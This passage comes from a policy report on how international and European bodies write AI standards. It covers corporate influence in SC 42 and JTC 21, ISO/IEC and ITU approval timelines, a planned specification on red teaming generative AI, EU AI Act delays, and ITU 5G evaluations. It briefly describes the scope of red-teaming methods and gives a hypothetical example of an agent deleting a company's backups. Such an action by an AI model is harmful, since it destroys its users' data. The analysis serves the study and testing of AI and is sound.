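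IBM lobbied hard against Microsoft, the first ballot failed despite the new members, and the objections led to real changes in the text, so it would be too simple to say that Microsoft bought a standard. But a company with offices and partners around the world could affect the vote in many countries at once, and the rules didn't require members who joined late to know the subject.

### The charge of capture

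Corporate Europe Observatory believes that large technology companies now have a similar hold on AI standards. One veteran of the process described a meeting where experts from seven countries voiced much the same opinion, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21. They have to present the position their national committee has agreed, but they can choose how strongly to argue for it.

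The Commission replied that these standards need people who know the technology, and that companies will be their main users. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to a ban but a weaker one to disclosure, since a consultant could name a client and still contribute.

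The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of influence than attendance figures, which show only who had the chance to exert it. A participant in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that US interests and large technology companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's standard on quality management, and the argument delayed that work by more than a year. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers.

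ISO had used a similar definition in its general guidance on risk since 2009, years before SC 42 existed, so technology companies did not invent the one they defended. The text suited them, but they lost. They seem to have influenced and delayed the outcome more than they controlled it.

But the check came from outside the committee. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. According to the same participant, nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 before the European committee took it up. No public authority above SC 42 can refuse a weak standard, so governments can only decline to use it.

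Rivalry between companies may also be a weaker safeguard for AI tests than it was for document formats. IBM had a commercial reason to find flaws in Microsoft's specification, whereas all AI developers would save money if the required tests were cheap and easy to pass. A developer that already tests thoroughly might still welcome a strict standard that burdens its competitors, but it would have to take part in the committee to argue for one.

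### When most voters host no frontier developer

Every country has telephone networks, so every ITU member knows something about running them. But only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make frontier models. Those two countries have two of the ITU's 194 votes and two of the 49 participating memberships in SC 42.

A government with no developer to protect may be more willing to accept a strict test, but it would find it harder to judge whether the test was good. Suppose SC 42 were voting on how many attempts evaluators should make before concluding that a model cannot break into a company's network. A national committee with no members who have run such tests would have to rely on whichever expert attended, quite possibly someone who works for a developer's local office or for one of its customers.

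A majority could also approve a demanding test over the objections of the countries that host the developers. The developers could ignore it unless a law or a large customer required it. Microsoft wanted the ISO label because it helped sell software to governments, but so far few AI developers have had a comparable reason to want one.

Wide membership is more useful for incident coordination. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil can report that an AI system failed without knowing how to build one, and their national standards bodies can judge whether a reporting form would work in their countries. SC 42 has already added AI incident reporting to its programme, and countries with no frontier developer would be voting on that subject from experience.

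## How an international standard is agreed and how long it takes

A country that wants SC 42 to write a standard for AI tests or incident reports has to take the idea through a fixed sequence of drafts and votes. The votes and comment periods for a full International Standard take about nine months in total, and the drafting usually takes longer than that. ISO and IEC merged their separate rulebooks into one that took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO (2026), so projects that SC 42 had already begun should finish under the new rules.

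### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC rulebook (2026) sets out six main stages for developing a standard. An optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months can come before them, for subjects not yet ready for a proposal.

| Stage | Time for votes or comments | What the draft needs to go on | What happens to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of them | A vote against counts only if it comes with a reason |
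| Working draft | None fixed | Agreement among the experts in a working group | The experts settle them |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, in the chair's judgement | The committee must answer every comment |
| Enquiry | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | The committee answers them and may change the text |
| Approval | 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry | They wait for the next revision, unless the draft fails |
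| Publication | Up to 6 weeks | Nothing further | Editors correct errors only |

Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted on a proposal, 33 would have to support it. The committee can ask the management board of ISO or IEC to accept experts from fewer than five countries when only a few countries have the necessary knowledge. Frontier evaluation might qualify for this exception, but other countries could reasonably hesitate to adopt a test written by experts from two or three countries.

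Opposition from large countries does not always stop a project at this stage. In October 2024, SC 42 decided to ballot guidance on the quality of generative AI output. Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States objected, and four other countries abstained, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). A project with nearly the same title was on the committee's list of approved work by 2025.

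Most of the bargaining over the text would probably happen at the committee stage. Suppose the draft required developers to give testers a version of the model without safeguards, and the American delegation kept objecting. The chair would have to decide whether this was sustained opposition from an important party, which would be hard to deny. The committee's leaders would have to try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they could send the draft forward even if they failed. The United States could appeal, and it would have one vote at the enquiry stage, like everyone else.

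A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs changes, the committee revises it and usually holds the final vote. If it fails, the committee can hold another vote, lasting eight weeks, on a revised text, return the draft to the committee stage, turn it into a less formal document or drop it.

Nobody can make technical changes during the six-week final vote. If researchers discovered a new way around models' safeguards in that time, national bodies could reject the draft or leave the discovery for a later edition.

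The four rounds of voting and comment take 38 weeks at their default lengths. The chair can shorten the first round and skip the committee draft, and a draft that needs no changes also skips the final vote. The theoretical minimum is therefore 20 weeks plus drafting time. Few drafts on a disputed subject are likely to come close to that.

The rules now cancel a project automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that several laboratories spend trying out a test method does not count towards the limit. This exclusion makes sense for AI evaluation, where a method may seem clear as written but give different results when different people use it. It also means that a well-tested standard could take longer than the limit.

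SC 42 was using long timetables before this rule. At its October 2024 meeting, it moved three projects to a 36-month schedule and supported nine-month extensions for two others. One of these, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, received a new publication date of 30 April 2027, over Britain's objection.

### Shorter routes

Committees can publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing. After the proposal and drafting, it needs only one eight-week vote, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour. The committee draft is optional, and there is no enquiry among all national bodies. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, like a full standard, but ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject. A committee can later convert a specification into an International Standard through further votes.

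A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent market needs, is quicker still. A simple majority can approve it in an eight-week ballot. If another organisation has already published the text, the committee chair can start that ballot without a separate vote. The document expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it. In principle, SC 42 could adopt an AI security institute's published test protocol this way within a few months, although approval by a bare majority would give it less authority.

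The adoption process has replaced the fast-track that Ecma used for Microsoft's document format. Like the fast-track, it lets outside organisations submit finished texts. An organisation first applies to become a "Recognized Submitter", which takes an eight-week ballot. The committee then votes for four weeks on whether to consider the document, and all national bodies vote on it for 12 weeks. The ballots take 24 weeks in total, or 16 if the organisation is already a Recognized Submitter.

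Microsoft's format got a second chance after its first vote failed. Under the new, stricter rules, a document that fails its vote, or passes but needs immediate technical changes, can continue only through the normal stages.

Some groups that write AI tests could use this route. In 2024 SC 42 approved a liaison with MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, under a category that lets MLCommons propose new work. How long the process took would depend on whether national bodies were willing to accept the proposed text without changes.

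### The ITU's two procedures

The ITU's standardisation sector approves most of its Recommendations through a quick procedure called the alternative approval process. Once a study group considers a draft ready, it gives its consent and the ITU posts the text for a four-week "last call". If nobody sends substantive comments, the text is final without a vote. Otherwise, the drafters try to resolve the comments and post a revised version for three more weeks, or the study group decides at its next meeting, where the text passes unless two or more of the member states present object. An uncontested draft can be approved in about two months.

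The traditional approval process is for texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on telephone numbering or tariffs. The director of the sector gives governments at least three months' notice and asks whether the study group may decide on the text at a later meeting. At least 70% of the governments that reply have to agree. At that meeting, a single government can block approval. Because the text has to wait for the meeting, the process can take most of a year.

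Neither figure includes drafting, so they are not directly comparable with the 36-month limit in ISO and IEC. The quick procedure would probably suit a benchmark or a common format for incident reports. But if the text listed which incidents companies must report, governments could argue that it had regulatory implications and ask for the slower procedure. The United States, which tried to ban all ITU work on AI governance, could then block the text on its own, which it cannot do in SC 42.

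### Singapore's project on testing generative AI

Singapore's project on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*), belongs to a series on testing AI systems. Enterprise Singapore announced it on 20 April 2026 as "a new international standard" and the first of its kind for generative AI, though the announcement's subtitle has the more accurate "new proposed standard". The vote on the proposal had ended ten months earlier. ISO lists the project as a Technical Specification, so it will not go to all national bodies for an enquiry vote.

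| Date | ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Anthropic's releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Proposal vote opens (estimate) | |
| 10 June 2025 | Proposal vote closes | |
| 12 September 2025 | Project begins | |
| April 2026 | SC 42 meets in Singapore, with the project on its agenda | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations |
| June 2026 | ISO still has it at the start of the drafting stage | Claude Fable 5, for general use |
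| November 2026 | Probably still in drafting | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid to late 2027 | Publication (projection) | |

The opening date assumes that the vote lasted the default 12 weeks and closed on 10 June, the date in ISO/IEC's record. The project's start date comes from DIN, the German standards body, which still listed it as an approved work item in July 2026. In June, ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, but noted that a working group had prepared a draft. The drafters had evidently made some progress, but not enough to reach the next formal stage.

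The publication date depends mainly on how long the drafting takes. ISO/IEC's companion project on red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, began on 15 April 2025. DIN still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026, more than 16 months later. If Part 8 needs 18 months of drafting, its final vote would open in March 2027 and close in May.

Publication could follow soon after the vote. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview of AI testing, ended on 4 August 2025, and the document entered the publication stage the next day. But committees may take up to 16 weeks to submit the text after members agree on it, and any technical changes would require another vote. A reasonable estimate for Part 8's publication is therefore mid to late 2027.

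It could take much longer. Part 8 is supposed to build on Part 7, so a delay to Part 7 may delay Part 8. If the 36-month limit runs from September 2025, the final vote could open as late as September 2028, with publication in early 2029.

### What the specification would cover

According to the proposal that ISO/IEC put to the vote, Part 8 would cover systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. The proposal's examples of risks are false statements, toxic output, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. Part 8 would guide testers in red teaming and in benchmarking, where they score answers against a target set in advance. It would also explain how to interpret and document the results.

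Systems that produce images, sound or video fall outside this scope. The proposal does not mention agents, which are harder to classify. An agent receives text and usually issues its commands as text, but it does harm through what those commands do in other systems, sometimes after dozens of steps. A tester who reads replies to single prompts could easily miss the point at which an agent deletes a company's backups.

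It does not name dangerous capabilities either, though it includes "potential for misuse" among the things red teamers look for. A tester following Part 8 could ask a chatbot for help making a pathogen, but a refusal would reveal little about the model's underlying ability. The proposal does not cover elicitation, testing a version without safeguards, or setting a threshold for action.

Part 8 also limits its red teaming to attacks through prompts. The proposal excludes model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in that data). Retraining a model to remove its safeguards would presumably be out of scope too. The proposal's stated reason for the limit is that governments and companies mostly red-team through prompts.

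Part 8 will be "qualitative" and will also deliberately omit quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could therefore try 50 prompts and another 50,000, and both could say they had followed the specification, even if the first missed a serious weakness that the second found. This makes it harder to achieve the comparable results that Singapore expects from the project, but the text will not become obsolete when testers find that they need more attempts.

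Part 7's guidance on red teaming is meant for every type of AI system, so it could apply to agents. It covers how to identify risks, choose lines of attack, plan the exercise and report the findings. But because the guidance has to suit systems as different as chatbots, medical scanners and self-driving cars, it is unlikely to be very specific about any of them.

SC 42 has also voted on a proposal for a full standard on evaluating large language models, in a ballot that closed on 9 December 2025. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* expressly excludes proprietary language models from its scope. If that wording survives, the standard will not apply to the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

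### How many models per standard

Anthropic's three releases between April and November 2026 came about three and a half months apart on average. Part 8 will have taken around 30 months if the proposal vote opened in March 2025 and publication comes in September 2027. At that pace, Anthropic alone would release eight or nine models in 30 months, or 13 or 14 if the project ran until early 2029.

But not every release is a new generation. Claude Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, so a stricter count would treat those two as one generation and Fable 5.2 as the next. The gap between generations is then five to seven months, depending on which of the first two models it is measured from, and four to six generations would pass during the 30 months. Both counts are rough because they use one company's releases over less than a year. Counting every developer's releases would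 raise the number considerably.

How often a new model makes an existing test inadequate matters more. A method that worked for Fable 5 may work as well for Fable 5.2. Mythos Preview is a harder case, because Anthropic restricted it over a leap in hacking ability. Tests for bias or false statements would not have helped measure that leap, even if SC 42 had published Part 8 by then.

### Which parts of an evaluation can stay fixed

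Supporters of standards can reply that a committee doesn't need to keep up with every model, because it can fix the method and vocabulary and leave the tests to people who can update them more often. SC 42 already does something like this. Parts 2 and 3 of the testing series cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and MLCommons can change those benchmarks without a vote of national bodies.

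But an example is not binding, so a laboratory could follow Part 2 and use a completely different benchmark. SC 42 could require one version of the MLCommons benchmark to make results comparable, but that version would become outdated like any other test. It could instead require the latest version, but then MLCommons would decide what the standard required, and national bodies might object.

ISO and IEC have procedures for material that changes often. A committee can ask for a maintenance agency to keep a document up to date, or publish a standard as a database. Either might work for a list of known attack types or a set of reporting codes. Neither is suitable for the test tasks themselves, because developers could train their models on published tasks, and some tasks would be dangerous to publish.

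The vocabulary is less settled than the reply assumes. SC 42 published its basic AI terminology in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The committee's amendment on generative AI was still a draft when the European enquiry on it closed in November 2025. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) has a planned European publication date of 17 March 2027. Part 8 is supposed to take its generative AI terms from the amendment.

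General methods can also become outdated quickly. SC 42 published a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems in January 2024, and by February 2026 its entry (ISO/IEC, 2024) marked it for revision. The new rules let a committee leave a first edition unchanged for up to five years, so a revision after two years is early. The committee may keep much of the text, but it still has to draft a new edition and vote on it.

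The rules most likely to last are those about what testers must record and disclose, including the exact version of the model, the access they had, whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model could use and how many attempts they made. A rule fixing the number of attempts at ten might soon be useless, but testers could still report the number if they made ten thousand. Part 8 could require this reporting without prescribing any quantities. Readers could then see why two laboratories disagreed, although the reporting would not improve a weak test.

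Two other rules should last as the technology changes: evaluators must define the threat and set the threshold in advance, and they must report results with and without safeguards separately. Requirements to store hazardous material securely and to disclose testers' financial links to the developer do not depend on the technology either.

The planning, documentation and follow-up for red teaming in Part 7 could remain useful for years, but a list of attacks would not. Even a basic method, such as testing only through prompts, can become too narrow once models use tools and work for hours without supervision.

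Test tasks, thresholds and elicitation techniques change fastest, so evaluators have to be free to update them between releases. If SC 42 had written hacking tasks into a first draft of Part 8 in September 2025, the tasks would have been written seven months before Mythos Preview and would reach laboratories about a year and a half after it.

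## When a law waits for standards: the EU AI Act

SC 42's delays have little effect outside the committee. Delays in its European counterpart, JTC 21, are more serious because EU lawmakers built much of the AI Act around standards that JTC 21 had not yet written. When the standards were late, lawmakers postponed some of the Act's main obligations by a year or more.

### How the European system works

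Since 1985 the EU has usually limited its product-safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. A law might require that a machine's blades do not injure its operator, and a standard would specify the distance between the guard and the blade.

The European Commission requests a standard from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, and a committee writes it. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law. A company can use another method, but it has to prove that the method is good enough. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives the example of radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the EU recognised cybersecurity standards in 2025.

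The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the European Commission must monitor the work on them in detail. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said its checklist requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. If a standard falls short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but it had no plans to do so for AI.

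### What the AI Act asks of a committee

JTC 21's standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, banks assess credit or police investigate crime. To protect people's fundamental rights, health and safety, the Act requires providers of these systems to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the systems against attack.

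Rights are much harder to standardise than blade guards. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Engineers can measure that gap, but the committee would have to decide whether it is acceptable, and whether equal error rates matter more than inviting equal shares of men and women to interview. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, no useful tool can achieve both.

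If the standard left the choice to each company, it could fail the Commission's test on arbitrary choices. But if it set a fixed limit, a private organisation would be deciding how much unequal treatment the law allows. The committee could compromise by requiring companies to measure the gap, explain it and record what they did about it. That would be easier to agree on but would give the rejected applicants less protection.

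### Two definitions of risk

JTC 21 could not solve the problem by adopting SC 42's existing standards, because the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over "foundational differences" in the concept of risk.

ISO generally defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation that uses ISO/IEC 42001 starts from its own objectives. The AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, whoever suffers it.

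In the hiring example, the employer might fill every post on time and face little danger of a lawsuit, so it could reasonably call the risk low under ISO's definition. The Act, however, requires the tool's provider to count the harm to the women the tool rejected. ISO/IEC 42001 asks organisations to assess their systems' impact on individuals and society, but largely leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act.

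The same problem would arise in frontier evaluation. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the developer might lose far less than the victims. An evaluator who considered only the developer's objectives could rank that danger below a long service outage.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal. It set a deadline of April 2025, according to a chronology from the Council of the European Union. When Commission officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

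In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The high-risk obligations were due to apply in the same month, so even if the committee had met the deadline, the Commission would have had no time to check the standards and companies would have had no time to adopt them.

By October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, which was already too late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two emergency measures that their technical boards adopted. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would receive the results for information and final comments.

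The boards also shortened the approval procedure. CEN and CENELEC normally hold an enquiry and then a final vote, as ISO does. Under the emergency rules, a draft that passed the enquiry would skip the final vote, and the committee would leave any comments for the next version. A national body that found a serious error would have to vote against the whole draft or accept the error until the committee revised the standard.

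Within days, the leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC to object. They argued that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a client note from the law firm CMS, reports that consensus was proving especially difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would still be open to everyone.

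The project leaders' objection is sound, although they had a personal stake because the decision took work away from them. An enquiry shows whether countries will accept a finished text, but most of the compromises behind a consensus happen earlier, while experts can still change the wording.

### Changing the law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start date of the high-risk obligations depend on when standards were ready. Stand-alone systems would have to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was available, and by December 2027 at the latest. AI built into regulated products would have to comply 12 months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest.

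Industry groups disagreed about whether to link the start of the obligations to the availability of standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), records that SME United, which represents small businesses, considered the link necessary. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecom companies, wanted the obligations to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates. Campaign groups disputed the need for any delay.

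A movable date would have given companies with experts in JTC 21 an incentive to slow the committee down, because they could have postponed their own obligations, up to the final dates. Parliament and the member states instead fixed the dates at the Commission's final dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original obligations would have applied.

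The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The postponement might therefore have happened even if the standards had been ready on time.

The delay will have effects after December 2027. A provider that has put a type of high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement gave providers 16 more months to bring stand-alone systems under this exemption.

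The amendment did not satisfy critics of the Act either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only provided more time.

### Where the standards stand

By December 2026, only EN 18286 among these standards had clearly completed the whole process. The table shows its status and the others' July status, as listed in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), with a later forecast for cybersecurity.

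| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, legal effect from 14 October |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry finished, another vote to come |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In enquiry until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In enquiry until 30 July, publication forecast for January 2027 |
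| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Enquiry expected in September |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date on which EN 18286 gained legal effect, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives the cybersecurity forecast. The Danish list does not include the standard on conformity assessment, which JTC 21 is also writing.

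CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". A company that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption that its quality management complies with the Act, but it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and its data are suitable.

At least two of the standards, those on bias and data quality, could not meet the late 2026 target. A 12-week enquiry opening in September would close between late November and late December, and the Commission would still have to assess the published text.

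EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to appear in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management and cybersecurity standards would gain legal effect in April 2027, and those on bias and data in August or September. Companies would have only about three months to apply the bias and data standards before the obligations begin. Skipping the final vote could save some time, but EN 18286 went through that vote, so its timeline can't be used to estimate how much.

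### Why the standards were late

The timetable explains much of the first missed deadline. JTC 21 had 23 months from the Commission's request and only nine from the publication of the final Act. ISO and IEC allow 36 months. Smith also points out that the Commission requested standards in areas with no established technical practice to describe.

A shortage of experts probably contributed. Smith mentions the standards organisations' limited resources, and the estimate that no more than five people write the texts also suggests a shortage. But the technical boards responded by having a smaller group finish the drafts. They seem to have thought the existing experts could do the work if fewer people had to agree at each step.

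The order in which the standards advanced is consistent with disputes over values causing delays. Quality management, which is mostly about how a company organises its work, came first, while bias and data quality had not reached the enquiry by July 2026. But the order would be the same if bias were harder to measure. Standards can also be very late when no one's rights are in dispute. Smith notes that Europe's cement standard has been under revision for over a decade.

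The evidence that industry tactics delayed the standards is mixed. The campaign for ISO/IEC 42001 reportedly delayed the quality management standard, but JTC 21 still finished that standard first, so the campaign cannot explain why the others are further behind. Business groups lobbied for later dates, and the Commission estimated that the postponement would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. This does not prove that business groups delayed the standards, and many companies wanted them because complying without them costs more.

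The unrealistic timetable is the best-supported explanation for the failure in 2025. Disagreement and technical difficulty are more likely causes of the delays since then, but outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed because JTC 21's minutes and working papers are not public.

### A different route for frontier models

None of these standards is specifically for frontier models, which the Act covers under separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Harmonised standards could not have been ready by then, so lawmakers provided for a code of practice that developers could use in the meantime.

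The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts chosen by the Office wrote the text and revised it through three public drafts. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the rules applied.

The code's chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, names four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign must test their models for these risks, use up-to-date methods to draw out the models' abilities, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. They also commit to reporting serious incidents. SC 42's planned specification on testing generative AI is much narrower.

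The code took a little over nine months. EN 18286 took 41 months from the first request to legal effect, or 27 from the publication of the Act. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EN 18286, because the code's drafters began with a finished law and wrote for a small number of developers, while the standard has to suit companies of every size and sector.

Far more people could help draft the code than could take part in JTC 21, and they did not need a national body to nominate them. But they had no vote, whereas national bodies in CEN and CENELEC can reject a draft. The appointed experts decided which comments to accept, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the large developers had separate workshops with those experts.

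A harmonised standard gives developers a presumption of compliance, but the code of practice does not. Developers can still use the code to show that they meet their obligations, provided the European Commission has judged it adequate. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it has endorsed the code. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited.

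In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is unlikely to pursue a developer that follows a code the Commission has endorsed, although a court could disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must comply with the Act.

The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which could eventually replace the code. But the European Commission's 2025 standards request covers only high-risk systems, and the further request that the amending regulation requires covers only high-risk AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws.

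Such standards would give developers more legal certainty and give national bodies a vote. They would also be harder to update. If a new model made a testing method inadequate, the AI Office could convene experts to revise the code, but a harmonised standard would have to go back through JTC 21, an enquiry and the Commission's assessment.

ISO or the ITU could borrow the code's drafting method, in which a few appointed experts write and many others comment. But developers had a strong reason to take part in the European process, because the AI Office would enforce the law behind the code. Neither ISO nor the ITU has comparable power over them.

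## When the ITU evaluates a technology itself

The ITU cannot force AI developers to have their systems tested, but it has organised evaluations that companies joined voluntarily. It has judged candidate technologies for 5G, helped choose the formats used to compress much of the world's video, and tried to benchmark medical AI. In each case, outsiders did nearly all the testing.

### How the ITU chose 5G technologies

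On 22 March 2016 the ITU invited proposals for radio interfaces for IMT-2020, its official name for 5G. A radio interface is the set of technical rules by which phones and masts exchange signals. Companies valued the ITU's approval partly because its radio treaty identifies frequency bands for IMT technologies.

In late 2017 the ITU published its minimum requirements and a method for checking them. They included the following thresholds.

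| Quantity | Minimum for 5G | How evaluators checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak download speed | 20 gigabits per second | Calculation |
| Peak upload speed | 10 gigabits per second | Calculation |
| Delay on the radio link, ordinary broadband | No more than 4 milliseconds | Calculation |
| Delay on the radio link, critical uses | No more than 1 millisecond | Calculation |
| Reliability, critical uses | 99.999% of short messages arrive within 1 millisecond | Simulation |
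| Connected devices | 1 million per square kilometre | Simulation |
| Bandwidth | At least 100 megahertz | Inspection of the design |

A candidate had to pass in five settings, including an indoor hotspot, a dense city and the countryside. The method fixed details such as the distance between masts, so evaluators who got different results could look for an error instead of arguing about assumptions.

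Evaluators could assess the proposed design without building a network. 5G PPP, a research partnership between the EU and industry, describes its own evaluation as a mix of simulation, calculation and inspection. Engineers can work this way because they can model radio waves well. Testers have no comparable way to calculate from an AI model's design whether it could break into a company's network, so they need the model itself.

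Fifteen "independent evaluation groups" registered to do the testing and thirteen delivered final reports, according to ITU's *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (2020). The groups came from Europe, North America, Africa, India, China, Japan and South Korea. Their independence was fairly loose. ATIS in the United States and TTA in South Korea each ran one, although both belong to 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations whose technology they were assessing. The ITU also considered the proponents' evaluations of their own proposals.

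Publishing the submissions made up for some of this. ITU staff posted the submissions they received on the ITU's website, as its process document had set out, so a competitor with the right software could check a suspicious result. That safeguard would be hard to copy for an unreleased AI model.

The ITU received seven complete submissions. Two came from 3GPP, and those from China and South Korea were technically identical to 3GPP's, so the ITU reused 3GPP's evaluation results for them. All ten relevant reports on 3GPP's main proposal found that it met the requirements. A proposal from TSDSI, an Indian standards organisation, passed based on two reports.

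Working Party 5D, the group of governments and companies that ran the process, accepted these five submissions in mid-2020, and member states approved the detailed specifications in early 2021. Operators in South Korea and the United States had already launched 5G in April 2019, three months before the ITU's submission deadline. The ITU largely confirmed a choice the industry had already made, and no company had to delay a product to wait for the result. A government that wanted to test an AI model before release would be asking the company to accept that delay.

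### When the evaluators disagreed

The other two submissions were harder to evaluate. One came from ETSI and the DECT Forum, an industry group that promotes the radio technology used in cordless phones, and the other from Nufront, a Chinese company.

Four groups evaluated the new DECT component. Three thought it failed the test for highly reliable, low-delay connections. The fourth thought it passed that test but could not tell whether it could serve enough devices. Eight reports evaluated Nufront's proposal. Six found at least one failure, one was inconclusive, and one found that it passed every test.

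The ITU could have rejected both, but it sent them back "on an exceptional basis" for another evaluation with additional material. This ran on a separate timetable so that the other five would not have to wait. Fourteen groups registered for the second round, according to the ITU, but only six reported on DECT.

| Opinion on the DECT component | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 0 groups | 3 groups |
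| Passed one test, no conclusion on the other | 1 group | 2 groups |
| Failed the reliability test | 3 groups | 0 groups |
| No conclusion on either test | 0 groups | 1 group |

The ITU then confirmed that DECT met the requirements (ITU, *The outcome of ‘Way Forward’ Option 2*, 2022). One of the six groups was the evaluation group of ETSI, whose DECT committee was a proponent of the technology. ETSI's evaluation group had not reported in the first round.

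The ITU gave the applicant the benefit of the doubt, which was defensible for a radio technology. Nobody in the second round found that DECT failed, and if the ITU was too generous, the likely result was a technology that few operators would buy. But if three of six laboratories could not rule out that an AI model would help someone attack a power grid, a government might reasonably want the doubt to count against the applicant. The ITU would have to settle that rule before the tests began, because countries would find it much harder to agree once they knew whose model was in doubt.

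### The timetable for 6G

The ITU is using the same process for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030, and has also used it for satellite 5G. *Outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (ITU, 2024) reports the satellite results.

Working Party 5D agreed the minimum requirements for 6G in February 2026, and its parent study group was due to approve them in December, according to IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026), a blog post from an engineers' association. Submissions open in February 2027. They close two years later, according to IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP 5D Timeline for submission, evaluation process & consensus building* (2025). The remaining 6G dates in the table come from ITU's schedule.

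| Step | 5G | 6G |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | March 2016 | October 2024 |
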